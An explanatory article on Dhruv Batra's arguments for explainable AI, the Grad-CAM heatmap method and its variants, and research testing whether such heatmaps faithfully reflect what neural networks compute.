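# Dhruv Batra, Grad-CAM and explainable deep networks

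## Why Batra wanted AI systems to explain themselves

Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) shows which regions of an image raised a neural network's score for a given answer. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, it produces one heatmap for "cat", brightest over the cat, and another for "dog". Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced it in *Grad-CAM* (2017), at the International Conference on Computer Vision, as a way of making such networks "more transparent and explainable".

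The paper has six authors: Ramprasaath Selvaraju, Michael Cogswell, Abhishek Das, Ramakrishna Vedantam, Devi Parikh and Dhruv Batra. Batra, then an assistant professor at Georgia Tech who also worked at Facebook's AI research laboratory, is listed last, where computer scientists usually put a senior supervisor. His curriculum vitae lists Cogswell and Das among his doctoral students; both finished in March 2020. The method is joint work, but Batra also argued under his own name that people need such a method, in talks, grant announcements and interviews from 2016 onward.

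A neural network is a program built from many small units in layers, each of which turns many incoming numbers into one and passes it on. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, called weights, until the outputs match known answers. AlexNet, a well-known network for labelling photographs, has over 60 million weights. The computer scientist Jason Yosinski said in Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* (2016) that to claim some understanding of the network, "you'd have to have some understanding of these 60 million numbers."

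AlexNet is a convolutional neural network (CNN), which processes an image through layers of small learned filters. Each filter responds to a pattern, perhaps an edge in an early layer and an ear or a wheel in a later one. Its responses form a grid of numbers called a feature map, with high values where the pattern occurs in the image. A gradient measures how much an output, such as the score for "dog", changes when one of these values changes slightly. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight each feature map by its importance to an answer, then adds the weighted maps together. The result is a coarse heatmap, a type of saliency map, which marks the parts of an input that a method rates as important to a model's output.

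Much of Batra's work on explanation used visual question answering (VQA), a task he helped establish in 2015. The program receives an image and a free-form question about it, such as "What color are the bananas?", and must give a short answer. VQA suits the study of explanations because a program can do well at it for bad reasons. Most bananas in photographs are yellow, so a program that answers "yellow" without using the image will usually be right.

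An explanation of such an answer is faithful if it reflects what the model computed and convincing if the person reading it finds it reasonable, and it can be one without the other. If the model guessed from the wording of the question, a heatmap highlighting the bananas would still convince most people, but it would be wrong about how the model reached its answer. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University who builds models simple enough to read directly, raised this worry about after-the-fact explanations with Nautilus: "Do you just pick the one you 'want' to be correct?"

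### The argument from failure

In *Towards Transparent AI Systems*, the abstract of a talk at the International Computer Vision Summer School in July 2016, Batra complained that intelligent systems typically fail "without warning or explanation" and leave the user wondering why. He blamed a lack of transparency. With a few exceptions, he wrote, researchers had focused on good predictions and left users with "inscrutable black boxes that cannot be understood or trusted". He gave talks on explainable VQA at seven venues between July 2016 and December 2017, including the summer school and Google DeepMind.

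A transparent network can still give a wrong answer, but Batra wanted people to be able to find out why and, ideally, to predict the failure.

His group already had an example from a study of VQA networks led by Das and another student, Harsh Agrawal. The networks examined only a small patch of the image at a time, so the researchers could track which parts of the image each network used. When asked what covered a bedroom window, people looked at the window, but the networks focused on the bed. According to The Verge's *Deep learning is creating computer systems we don't fully understand* (2016), people's attention maps matched one another at 0.63 but matched the networks' maps at only 0.26, on a scale where 1 means complete overlap.

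Batra thought the networks had learned from their training pictures what usually hangs in a bedroom, and so needed only to recognise a bedroom. "What machines are picking up on are not facts about the world," he told Nautilus. "They're facts about the dataset." His explanation fits the maps but remains a conjecture, because they show which parts of a picture the network used, not why. Still, a network of this kind would presumably go on naming the usual covering in a bedroom that had something else at the window, and its record on ordinary photographs would not reveal the problem.

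That same summer, Batra discussed a fatal crash of a Tesla on autopilot with The Verge. He said that for anyone relying on a black box, "there is no answer" to why the car failed to recognise the vehicle in front of it. He compared a good AI system to a pupil who can show the working behind an answer. When someone asks why a system gave an answer, he said, "you need to produce a reason that humans will agree with."

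That standard is questionable, because people's agreement with a reason shows only that it is convincing. The bedroom example was informative because nobody would have accepted its map as a good reason. If engineers trained or selected explanations for human agreement, they could hide the reliance on beds that Batra's students had found. His suggestion to compare machine attention with human attention as a safety check is sounder, because any disagreement would then be something to investigate.

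Other researchers doubted that explaining deep networks was the right goal. Rudin wanted to use readable rules from the start, at least in fields such as medicine and criminal sentencing. A case from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center supports her view. The hospital had always put pneumonia patients with asthma in intensive care, so they had done well, and a rule-based model therefore recommended sending such patients home. Doctors could see the rule and object to it, but a neural network trained on the same records had probably learned it too, where they couldn't see it. Zachary Lipton, then at the University of California, San Diego, argued nearly the reverse, that interpretability might hold models back and researchers could instead "place faith in empirical success".

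The Grad-CAM paper takes a position between these. Selvaraju and colleagues accepted that accuracy and interpretability usually pull against each other, and that deep networks give up readable parts for better performance. They chose to extract explanations from an accurate network after training, without redesigning or retraining it. This keeps the accuracy but is open to Rudin's objection that an explanation produced separately from the model can be unfaithful to it.

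### Grants for trustworthy systems

In February 2017, the US Office of Naval Research gave Batra a Young Investigator award of $510,000 over three years for a project called "Explainable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems". Batra summed up the problem as "How do we make AI trustworthy?" According to Georgia Tech's *Pair of IC Assistant Professors Earn Awards for Research* (2017), he planned first to develop deep networks that could explain their predictions, and then to study how the explanations affected "user trust and perceived trustworthiness", using VQA as the test case.

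The question and the study plan do not quite match. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, while trust and perceived trustworthiness are states of the person using it. An explanation could raise both trust and perceived trustworthiness without making the system any more reliable. Parikh's award, announced alongside Batra's, was for improving the system itself. It provided $85,681 from Google for a VQA dataset with less of the language bias that lets a model answer without using the image.

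From 2017 to 2021 Batra was also the lead academic investigator on a question-answering project in the Explainable AI programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. In December 2018 the Army Research Office chose him for an early-career award of $1 million over five years. In Georgia Tech's *Assistant Professor Dhruv Batra Earns Prestigious ECASE-Army Award* (2018), he again used self-driving cars as an example, saying that after a fatal accident the maker cannot just reply that "there was this machine learning box in there" and that nobody knows why it missed the other car.

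Batra received the Presidential Early Career Award for Scientists and Engineers in July 2019. Georgia Tech again announced $1 million over five years, in largely the same words. The two announcements appear to describe the same money, because Batra's CV lists the Army grant, titled "Towards Transparent Machine Perception Systems" and running from 2019 to 2024, but no separate presidential grant.

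### Three levels of maturity

In the Army announcement, Batra gave his fullest account of what explanations are for. He sorted AI technology into three levels of maturity and gave explanations a different purpose at each.

Level 1 is early-stage technology that only researchers use. They need explanations to find out where a system fails and how to improve it, or, as Batra put it, for "actionable insight".

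Level 2 covers technology that works well enough, within a narrow range, to ship. His examples were face detection and fingerprint readers. Here explanations are meant to create appropriate trust, which means relying on a system when it is reliable and not otherwise. Someone who understands that face detection works poorly in bad light can move to better light. On this view, an explanation may succeed by making a user more wary, so a study that only asked whether people trusted a system more would not show whether the explanation had worked.

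Level 3 is the fairly small set of tasks at which machines clearly beat people, such as chess and Go. Players already trust the machine to play well and don't need to repair it. Batra said they want an explanation "so that you can improve yourself."

He expected his techniques to help at every level but placed his own experiments between Levels 1 and 2, mainly in VQA.

Selvaraju and colleagues had already used this scheme before 2018, in the introduction to the Grad-CAM paper. They distinguished AI that is weaker than people (VQA), on par with them (image classification) and stronger than them (chess or Go). For these three levels, they gave explanations the same purposes: identifying failures, establishing "appropriate trust and confidence", and teaching humans to decide better. The introduction also contains, nearly word for word, the complaint from Batra's summer-school abstract that systems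 fail "spectacularly disgracefully, without warning or explanation". The introduction had six authors, so it counts as a shared position, though some of its phrasing had first appeared under Batra's name alone.

The one substantive difference is in the middle stage. In the 2017 text, this stage was only for AI that matches humans and works reliably. By 2018, Batra accepted a product that works only in a narrow range. This is closer to how companies release software and makes it more important for users to know the limits of that range.

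These benefits all depend on the heatmap being faithful to the network. An unfaithful heatmap could lead a researcher to repair the wrong fault, or a customer to trust a product where it is about to fail. But the Grad-CAM paper defines a good visual explanation as one that is class-discriminative, giving different maps for different answers about the same image, and high-resolution, showing fine detail. A map could have both qualities and still misrepresent the network. The paper also claims that its maps are more faithful than earlier ones, but treats this as a separate result that needs its own test.

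### Trust at Yutori

Batra and his collaborators ran yearly competitions on their VQA dataset until 2021. By then, he told CPO Club, a site for product managers, the best methods had reached human accuracy on it. Under his own scheme, the purpose of explanation should then have shifted from debugging to appropriate trust. A team he led at Meta later built an image question-answering model that shipped on the company's Ray-Ban smart glasses.

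Batra still talked about trust in late 2025, but he no longer proposed to earn it with explanations. By then he was chief scientist of Yutori, a company he had founded with Parikh and Das, two of his Grad-CAM co-authors. Yutori builds agents, AI programs that operate websites for their users. Its first product, Scouts, watches the web for whatever the user describes, such as a free campsite or a price drop, and reports back. In Stack Overflow's *AI agents for your digital chores* (2025), Batra explained why Scouts could read pages but not buy or book anything: "Mistakes are less costly." Letting it make bookings would be "an escalation of trust".

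Batra described a "staircase of trust" to CPO Club. Yutori began by asking for no logins and no credit card, and promised one clearly stated service. Once people had seen it work, they would want more, and the company could ask for more access. The steps come in this order because an agent can try again after misreading a page, but may be unable to undo submitting the wrong form. Batra thought caution was necessary because AI ability is "jagged". A chatbot that solves olympiad mathematics may also insist that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and users cannot guess which tasks will go wrong. This is hard to reconcile with the three levels, which assign a whole technology to one stage, because a jagged system can belong to Level 3 for one request and Level 1 for the next.

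Checking an agent's results can partly replace explaining its decisions. An agent may need many clicks to find a table for 6:30, and any of them could go wrong, but confirming the result takes one look at a screenshot of the reservation page. Batra called this screenshot "proof of work", and Yutori bases its evaluations on that difference in effort. The screenshot shows whether the agent succeeded, but not why the network chose each click. In practice, this approach is closer to Lipton's faith in empirical success than to the programme Batra set out in 2016. It suits tasks whose results are easy to inspect, but not ones like medical diagnosis, which nobody can verify from a screenshot.

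Yutori went further in April 2026 with Delegate, an agent that can act as well as read. SiliconANGLE's *Yutori launches Delegate to turn AI agents into proactive web workers* (2026) described settings that range from only planning, unless the user permits an action, to acting much more freely. It also described a window in which users can watch the agent navigate and fill in forms. This lets users see what the agent does, whereas a heatmap was meant to show the computation behind a model's behavior.

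In his own talk that year, published by AI Engineer as *Computer-use models will agentify the long tail of the web* (2026), Batra again treated the screenshot as the "source of the truth" about whether an action had worked, and did not discuss interpretability. On the podcast Chain of Thought the same year, he said that ordinary users will not care whether an agent works through a browser or another software interface, so long as it does what they asked. That remark was about how agents connect to software, so it does not show what he thought about explanation. His public arguments for explaining neural networks appear to end with the award announcements of 2018 and 2019.

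## How Grad-CAM computes a heatmap and why it spread

Grad-CAM generalises an older method, Class Activation Mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. CAM works only on networks with a particular ending. After its last convolutional layer, such a network averages each feature map into a single number, a step known as global average pooling, and then scores each class by a weighted sum of those numbers. Write $A_{ij}^k$ for the value of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ for the number of cells in a map, and $w_k^c$ for the weight that connects map $k$ to class $c$. The score for the class is then

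$$S^c = \sum_k w_k^c \, \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k$$

The second form yields the heatmap by changing only the order of the sums. The inner sum $\sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k$, multiplied by the constant $1/Z$, is cell $(i,j)$'s contribution to the score, so plotting these values shows where in the grid the score came from.

Many networks of the time did not end this way, including AlexNet and VGG-16, a deeper network for labelling photographs. They pass their last feature maps through several fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every unit in the layer before, so no single weight links a feature map to a class. To use CAM, researchers had to remove those layers and retrain the network. When Selvaraju and colleagues compared the two versions of VGG-16 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the altered network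 got 33.4% of its first guesses wrong, against 30.4% for the original. The heatmap also describes the altered network, which may not be the one researchers wanted to understand. The pooled ending may not suit captioning or visual question answering at all.

### From a score to a heatmap

Grad-CAM replaces CAM's learned weights with gradients, which a program can compute for almost any network without changing it. The program first runs the image through the network and picks a score $y^c$, such as the one for "cat". It uses the raw score, before the final step (the softmax) turns all the scores into probabilities adding up to 1, since the probability for "cat" can rise merely because the score for "dog" fell.

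The program then works backward from the chosen score to the last convolutional layer and finds the gradient at every cell of every feature map. It averages the gradients of each map into one weight:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

A positive weight means the score would rise if filter $k$ responded slightly more strongly across the whole image, and a negative weight means it would fall. Selvaraju and colleagues call this a "partial linearization" of the network because it treats everything after the last convolutional layer as a weighted sum. The approximation is accurate for small changes but may be quite wrong for large ones.

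The weights carry no information about place, but the feature maps do. The program therefore multiplies each map by its weight, adds the results and sets every negative value to zero, an operation called ReLU:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \right)$$

The program sets negative values to zero because the heatmap should show what raised the score, and cells with negative values probably belong to other objects. Finally, it enlarges the grid to the size of the image, rescales its values and lays it over the image in colour. For VGG-16 the grid has only 14 by 14 cells, each covering 16 by 16 pixels of a standard input, so the heatmaps look blurred.

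The last convolutional layer is a compromise because its filters respond to larger patterns than those of earlier layers, while its output still preserves positional information that the fully connected layers after it lose.

To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a network has two filters and a 2×2 grid, and the score is for "cat". Filter 1 responds to cats' ears and has a mean gradient of 0.2, while filter 2 responds to dogs' muzzles and has a mean gradient of −0.1.

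| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Map 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Map 1 × 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Map 2 × −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Weighted sum | 1.0 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| Heatmap | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The heatmap is bright at the top left, faint at the top right and dark below. The bottom right cell is dark because its evidence against "cat" outweighed its evidence for "cat", which was worth 0.4. A dark cell can therefore still have affected the network's output.

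On a network built for CAM, Grad-CAM produces the same heatmap as CAM, but with the negative values removed. The score in such a network depends on each cell of map $k$ through the factor $w_k^c/Z$, so the gradient is $w_k^c/Z$ at every cell, and its average, $\alpha_k^c$, is also $w_k^c/Z$. Rescaling the heatmap removes the constant $1/Z$, which is the same for all maps.

### What averaging can lose

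On other networks the gradients differ from cell to cell, and averaging them can hide those differences. Take a feature map [3, 0; 0, 0], with the semicolon separating the rows, and gradients [1, −1; 1, −1]. The mean gradient is 0, so the map gets weight 0 and adds nothing to the heatmap. Multiplying the map by the gradients cell by cell instead gives 3 at the top left, where the filter responded and its response raised the score.

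The opposite error is also possible. If a feature map is [2, 2; 0, 0] and its gradients are [4, 0; 0, 0], the mean gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM marks both top cells equally, although a small change in the top-right cell would not affect the score.

Draelos and Carin (2020) raised this objection in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*. Their variant, HiResCAM, skips the averaging and multiplies each feature map by its gradients cell by cell before adding the maps up:

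$$L^c_{\text{HiResCAM}} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k$$

The symbol $\odot$ stands for cell-by-cell multiplication. They proved that this map is correct for a network with exactly one fully connected layer after its last convolutional layer. The score of such a network is a sum of activations times weights, plus a constant, and the gradients are those weights. The value of each HiResCAM cell is therefore the amount that cell added to the score.

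Draelos and Carin trained two networks with this ending on everyday photographs to see how much the difference matters in practice. Grad-CAM's maps differed from HiResCAM's for all 20 kinds of object. The researchers also showed 250 pairs of maps to online workers without naming the methods. For most kinds of object, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's highlight bigger, rounder and more closely focused on the object. For dogs, they judged Grad-CAM's highlight bigger in 71% of answers and HiResCAM's bigger in 14%. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly better with hand-drawn outlines of the objects. Users judge Grad-CAM's maps by eye, which is awkward because a map can evidently look better by being less exact.

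The proof covers fewer networks than the paper's title suggests. Common designs such as ResNet and DenseNet end in global average pooling, so CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps at their last convolutional layer. Draelos and Carin had to modify both designs to make the maps differ. Neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM has a guarantee for VGG-16 and AlexNet, the networks in most of the original Grad-CAM experiments, because they have several fully connected layers. *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026), which used computer viruses converted into images, found the two methods' heatmaps strikingly similar at the last layer. HiResCAM takes no more computation, so there is little reason to prefer Grad-CAM where the proof applies, but the objection does not invalidate every published heatmap.

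### Guided Grad-CAM and counterfactual maps

A coarse heatmap can show that a network relied on the cat in an image without showing why it answered "tiger cat" rather than another breed. Guided Backpropagation, an older method, supplies the missing detail. It carries gradients back to the pixels, but at each ReLU it passes on only positive gradients, and only where the unit was active. This produces a sharp picture of edges and textures.

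Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the heatmap to the size of the image and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the picture from Guided Backpropagation. For "tiger cat", the product shows stripes, pointed ears and eyes, and leaves out the dog beside the cat. Selvaraju and colleagues also tried Deconvolution, a related method, but found that it left more artefacts.

Guided Backpropagation gives nearly the same picture for "cat" and for "dog", so only the coarse Grad-CAM heatmap makes their product class-discriminative. The stripes appear because they lie inside the region that Grad-CAM marked. They may well have led the network to choose "tiger cat", but the sharpness of the picture is not evidence that they did. Guided Grad-CAM also later failed the sanity checks that plain Grad-CAM passed.

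For a counterfactual map, Selvaraju and colleagues reverse the sign of every gradient and keep the rest of the procedure the same. In the worked example, the weights become −0.2 and 0.1, and the heatmap becomes [0, 0; 0.4, 0.2]. These are the negative values that the zeroing step removed before, with their signs reversed. On the photograph of a cat and a dog, the counterfactual map for "cat" highlights the dog, because removing the dog should make the network more confident about the cat. This is a prediction from gradients, and testing it would require covering the dog and running the network again.

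### Captions and questions

The score $y^c$ can be any output whose gradients a program can compute, not only a class score, so Grad-CAM works in cases where CAM does not.

Selvaraju and colleagues also applied Grad-CAM to a captioning network, which passes an image through VGG-16 and then generates a sentence. They computed the heatmap from the gradient of the caption's log probability. In one photograph, the heatmap marked a man and a pizza mentioned in the caption, but not a nearby woman whom the caption left out. The network had learned from pairs of images and sentences, without boxes showing which part of an image each word described.

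The VQA network combined an image with a question and chose among 1,000 answers, so Grad-CAM could treat it like a classifier. When asked the colour of a fire hydrant, the network answered "red", and the heatmap covered the red lower part. For the answer "yellow", the heatmap moved to the yellow cap, and for "yellow and red" it covered the whole hydrant. A version built on AlexNet answered "tennis ball" when asked what a person was hitting, but its heatmap did not cover the ball. The researchers concluded that it had guessed from context and might be risky to rely on.

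These heatmaps cover only the image, though the question also affects the answer. Rescaling makes this worse by stretching each map to its own maximum, so weak visual evidence can look as bright as strong evidence. In the banana example, the fruit could appear bright even if the network had guessed the answer from the question. Someone who wants to know how much the image mattered has to change or remove it and see whether the answer changes.

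### Which steps matter

Selvaraju and colleagues tested their design by changing one step at a time and measuring localization error on ImageNet. Localization error is the share of images for which the network's first guess or the box drawn from its heatmap doesn't match the labelled object. The error was 59.65% with the standard method and 74.98% without the zeroing step.

Averaging the gradients mattered much less. Taking the largest gradient in each map gave an error of 59.96%, and ignoring the signs of the gradients gave 58.19%, slightly better than the standard method. The researchers kept the signs because the maps looked a bit worse without them, and because the test hardly penalises a map for marking the wrong object, since most ImageNet photographs contain only one kind. Borrowing the backward rule from Guided Backpropagation lowered the error to 59.14% but made the maps worse at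 distinguishing between classes, while the rule from Deconvolution raised the error to 83.95%.

The maps got progressively worse at picking out the cat when computed from earlier layers. The comparison was by eye, but the result fits the account of what the filters detect, since an early filter receives input from only a small patch of the image.

The ablations show which choices help find objects, but these may not be the choices that best describe the network. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, a correct heatmap would highlight the water and score badly at locating the boats.

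### Uptake

Grad-CAM probably spread in large part because it takes little computation and is easy to use. It needs one forward pass and a partial backward pass, which stops at the last convolutional layer. The alternative of covering one patch of the image at a time and recording how the score changes needs a forward pass for every patch. Grad-CAM also works without retraining the network, as Selvaraju and colleagues stressed in a short 2016 paper. They released their code and an online demo.

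One online index of research papers lists 20,561 citations for the 2017 conference paper by Selvaraju and colleagues. In its March 2026 edition, the research-ranking service Paper Digest placed it third in influence among papers from that conference. Citations measure use and familiarity, and papers that criticise the method also add to the count.

Most users never write the formulas themselves. MATLAB, a commercial package for engineers, has a built-in function, *gradCAM*, which MathWorks recommends in its documentation for checking that a network "is focusing on the right parts of the data". For PyTorch, a common framework for neural networks, Jacob Gildenblat maintains the free library pytorch-grad-cam. It offers Grad-CAM alongside HiResCAM, Guided Backpropagation and more than a dozen other methods, and one snapshot recorded 35,467 downloads in a month. The library also has two smoothing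 options, listed under a heading about getting "nice looking" maps. Smoothing may remove noise, but it can also make a heatmap more convincing without revealing anything more about the network.

### Vision transformers

Many newer image models are vision transformers, which have no convolutional feature maps. A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and turns each into a list of numbers, called a token. It then applies attention, which updates each token with information from the others in varying proportions. A standard model adds a class token, which corresponds to no patch, and computes its output from that token alone.

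To apply Grad-CAM, a researcher has to choose a layer, drop the class token and arrange the remaining tokens back into a grid in patch order. Each position in the tokens' lists of numbers then serves as a feature map. *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays Using Deep Neural Network* (2025) gives the formulas, which differ from the earlier ones only in averaging over patches.

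The choice of layer is less settled. The pneumonia paper uses the output of the last block's final linear layer. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses a normalisation step after the last block, while Gildenblat suggests, for his library, one at the start of that block, before attention. The choice matters because patch tokens can no longer affect a class token after the last attention step, so their gradients there are zero. The pneumonia paper's formula would therefore give a blank map on a standard vision transformer. The formula needs a model that also uses the patch tokens for its final answer.

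In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted well over 100 plausible versions of Grad-CAM for even one standard model, depending on the choice of layer, type of feature and way of weighting. When they tried many of these on a photograph of a terrier, some maps marked the dog, some marked its surroundings, and some looked almost inverted. Rudin's worry about picking the explanation one wants applies here, since a researcher could try several versions and publish the most persuasive.

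Few papers that apply Grad-CAM to vision transformers give readers enough detail to check how the method was adapted. Wall and colleagues examined 175 papers that used Grad-CAM or a closely related method on these models. They found that 101 cited only methods designed for convolutional networks, and just 26 justified their adaptation or cited earlier work that had made one. The sample came mainly from an open-access repository of computer vision papers, the proceedings of one machine learning conference and a single journal, so the shares may differ elsewhere. Whatever the shares, "We used Grad-CAM" doesn't identify a specific procedure for a vision transformer, as it does for a convolutional network once the layer is known.

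### Models that write about images

Vision-language models, which take images and text and write a reply, need larger changes. Some combine the two through cross-attention, in which text tokens take in information from image tokens. Most of the later outputs of this step are arranged by word, so they can't be reshaped into an image grid. Wall and colleagues show how to use the attention values, which link each word to each image patch, to produce a separate map for every word.

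A model that writes its answer one token at a time also has no single score to explain. Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026) designed *DEX-AR* for this case. For each word the model produces, it takes the gradient of that word's score with respect to the attention values at every layer, and keeps the part that concerns image patches. Each layer has several attention heads that run in parallel, and DEX-AR gives more weight to those whose gradients are stronger for the image than for the text. It weights the words in a similar way to make one map for a whole sentence. In a reply about a woman in a floral dress, "floral" and "dress" should count for much more than "the".

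This filtering addresses the problem with the bananas, because words the model predicted mainly from the preceding text add little or nothing to the combined map. On a set of questions Bousselham and colleagues built to test it, filtering raised the ratio of relevant signal to noise from 9.16 to 96.12. *GLIMPSE* (2025), which presents another method for these models, argues that Grad-CAM inherits noisy gradients in deep networks and may not accurately reflect how they work. Both methods still use gradients to decide which parts of an image mattered to an output, but neither uses the single averaged weight that Grad-CAM gives each convolutional feature map.

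## Whether the heatmap reflects what the network computes

In their 2017 paper, Selvaraju and colleagues measured how well Grad-CAM's heatmaps locate objects and how well they match the effect of hiding parts of an image on the network's output. Only the second test is directly relevant to faithfulness, and its result was less impressive.

To test localization on ImageNet, Batra and his co-authors kept the parts of each heatmap above 15% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected piece. With VGG-16 and one guess per image, the label or the box was wrong for 56.51% of images using Grad-CAM and 57.20% using CAM. With five guesses, CAM had the lower error, 45.14% against Grad-CAM's 46.41%. The ablations described earlier gave a higher error for Grad-CAM, so those figures are not comparable with these.

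A wrong label counts as an error even if the box is right, and CAM needed the altered network, which mislabelled more images. The published error rates imply that when the first label was right, the box was also right 62.5% of the time for Grad-CAM and 64.3% for CAM. Grad-CAM's small lead on first guesses therefore came from leaving the classifier unchanged, since CAM's boxes were slightly better.

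Even accurate bounding boxes would not prove that the heatmap reflects what the network computes. Most ImageNet photographs show one large object near the middle, so a program that always highlighted the middle would often find the object without using the network.

Selvaraju and colleagues compared each heatmap with an occlusion map, which records how far the network's score falls when each patch of the image is covered. A rank correlation of 1 means both maps rank the parts of the image in the same order of importance, and 0 means no relation. Over 2,510 photographs, the correlation was 0.254 for Grad-CAM, 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.208 for CAM and 0.168 for Guided Backpropagation. The researchers concluded that Grad-CAM was more faithful than all existing methods.

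Grad-CAM beat the older methods it was compared with, but its correlation of 0.25 with the occlusion map is weak. For roughly bell-shaped data, two maps with this correlation would agree about 58% of the time on which of two random places matters more, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the disagreement may come from flaws in the occlusion map. A covered patch looks like nothing in the training photographs, and hiding one of a cat's ears may barely lower the score while the other is visible.

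### A dog in a picture of an "airliner"

Selvaraju and colleagues also tried Grad-CAM on an adversarial image, one altered to fool a network by changes too small to see. They altered a photograph of a cat and a dog until VGG-16 gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell from 0.40 to about 10⁻²⁰. The heatmap for "boxer" still marked the dog, and they took this to show "the robustness of Grad-CAM to adversarial noise".

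This is less surprising because Grad-CAM starts from the raw score for "boxer" and ignores the score for "airliner". The probabilities imply that the airliner score was about 46 points higher than the boxer score, but the boxer score need not have fallen much. Grad-CAM then rescales the heatmap, which removes any sign of a weak response.

The heatmap may correctly show which parts of the image support "boxer", but it does not show confidence. A user who saw only this map would not learn that the network had assigned almost no probability to a dog. The published example has maps for the cat and the dog, although the prediction that needed explaining was "airliner".

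### The sanity checks

A year later, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) published the best-known test of saliency methods in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They reasoned that a map meant to explain what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed.

In one check, they replaced the network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output and working down to the first layer, and compared the map with the original after each step. They also randomized single layers while leaving the rest intact. The largest network in the main experiments was Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, and they randomized it in 17 steps. The others were small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

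In the other check, they shuffled the labels of the digit and clothing pictures before training, so a picture of a 0 might be labeled 7. The networks memorized over 95% of these labels but could only guess on new pictures. If a method produces the same map for such a network as for a properly trained one, the map cannot explain how the trained network connects pictures with labels.

The researchers compared maps by eye and with four measures. Two were rank correlations, one using the signs of the values and one ignoring them. The third, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares brightness and pattern within small windows, and the fourth compares the directions of edges. All four were near zero when the team compared maps with random noise.

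Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the checks, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed. Grad-CAM's heatmaps changed as the weights became random, and shuffled labels made them more disconnected. The two guided methods produced almost the same pictures no matter how many layers were random. On a bone X-ray, Guided Backpropagation produced virtually the same picture for a network trained to estimate a child's age as for one with random weights.

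The guided pictures also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without a neural network. Adebayo and colleagues showed how this can happen in a network with one small filter. In that network, the gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that connect it to active units nearby. Across an even surface, the pattern of active units is the same around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge shows up in the map even if the filter is random.

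For some other methods, the result depended on the measure. With Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients while fading the image in from a blank one, a bird's outline stayed visible even after several blocks of layers had been randomized. The signed rank correlation dropped to zero almost at once, but the unsigned one stayed high.

Grad-CAM's pass has a similar complication. On Inception v3, its SSIM scores stayed high, in a cluster with the two guided methods that failed. The formula for SSIM suggests a reason. For two matching windows $A$ and $B$, it multiplies a fraction that compares their mean brightness by one that compares their patterns. The pattern fraction is

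$$\frac{k + 2\,\mathrm{cov}(A,B)}{k + \mathrm{var}(A) + \mathrm{var}(B)}$$

where var is the variance within a window, cov is the covariance between the two windows, and $k$ is a small constant. Adebayo and colleagues used windows five pixels wide. A Grad-CAM heatmap is a coarse grid enlarged to the size of the image, so it is almost flat within such a window. The variances and covariance are then close to zero, and the pattern fraction is close to 1. Where both maps are dark, so is the brightness fraction. Two unrelated smooth maps could therefore score as similar, in which case the result reveals more about SSIM than about Grad-CAM. This is an inference from the formula, but it is a reason to give the other measures more weight.

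*FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop-disease detection, repeated the randomization check on 40 images from the apple classes, and its results support Grad-CAM's earlier pass. The rank correlation between Grad-CAM's original and new maps was 0.39 after the final classifier was randomized and 0.18 after the whole network was. For SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, the correlation was still 0.81 after the classifier and the last block of layers were randomized.

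### Objections to the checks

The 0.39 is well above zero, but a faithful method might produce such a value. When only the classifier is randomized, Grad-CAM combines the same feature maps with new weights. Binder, Weber and colleagues made a general argument of this kind in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), proving that strong activations probably still dominate a unit's output after the weights above them are randomized. By their formula, if strong activations are at least ten times as large as an equal number of weak ones, the weak ones have at most about a 3% chance of contributing more. Explanations that track those contributions should therefore still partly resemble the originals.

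Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of such a network and found that many of its class scores changed little. A faithful map should then change little too, but a small change would count against the map under the check.

Noise creates the opposite problem, because pure noise gets an excellent score on the check. The covariance between unrelated noisy maps is near zero, which makes their SSIM very low. Plain gradients are noisy, which may be part of why they did so well. When Binder and colleagues hid image regions in the order each method ranked them, Guided Backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients, the reverse of the sanity-check result. They recommended using randomization only to see whether a map responds to the weights at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

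Their objections about surviving features apply mainly when some layers keep their trained weights. They are a weaker defense of a method whose picture stays the same after every layer is randomized, as Guided Grad-CAM's did.

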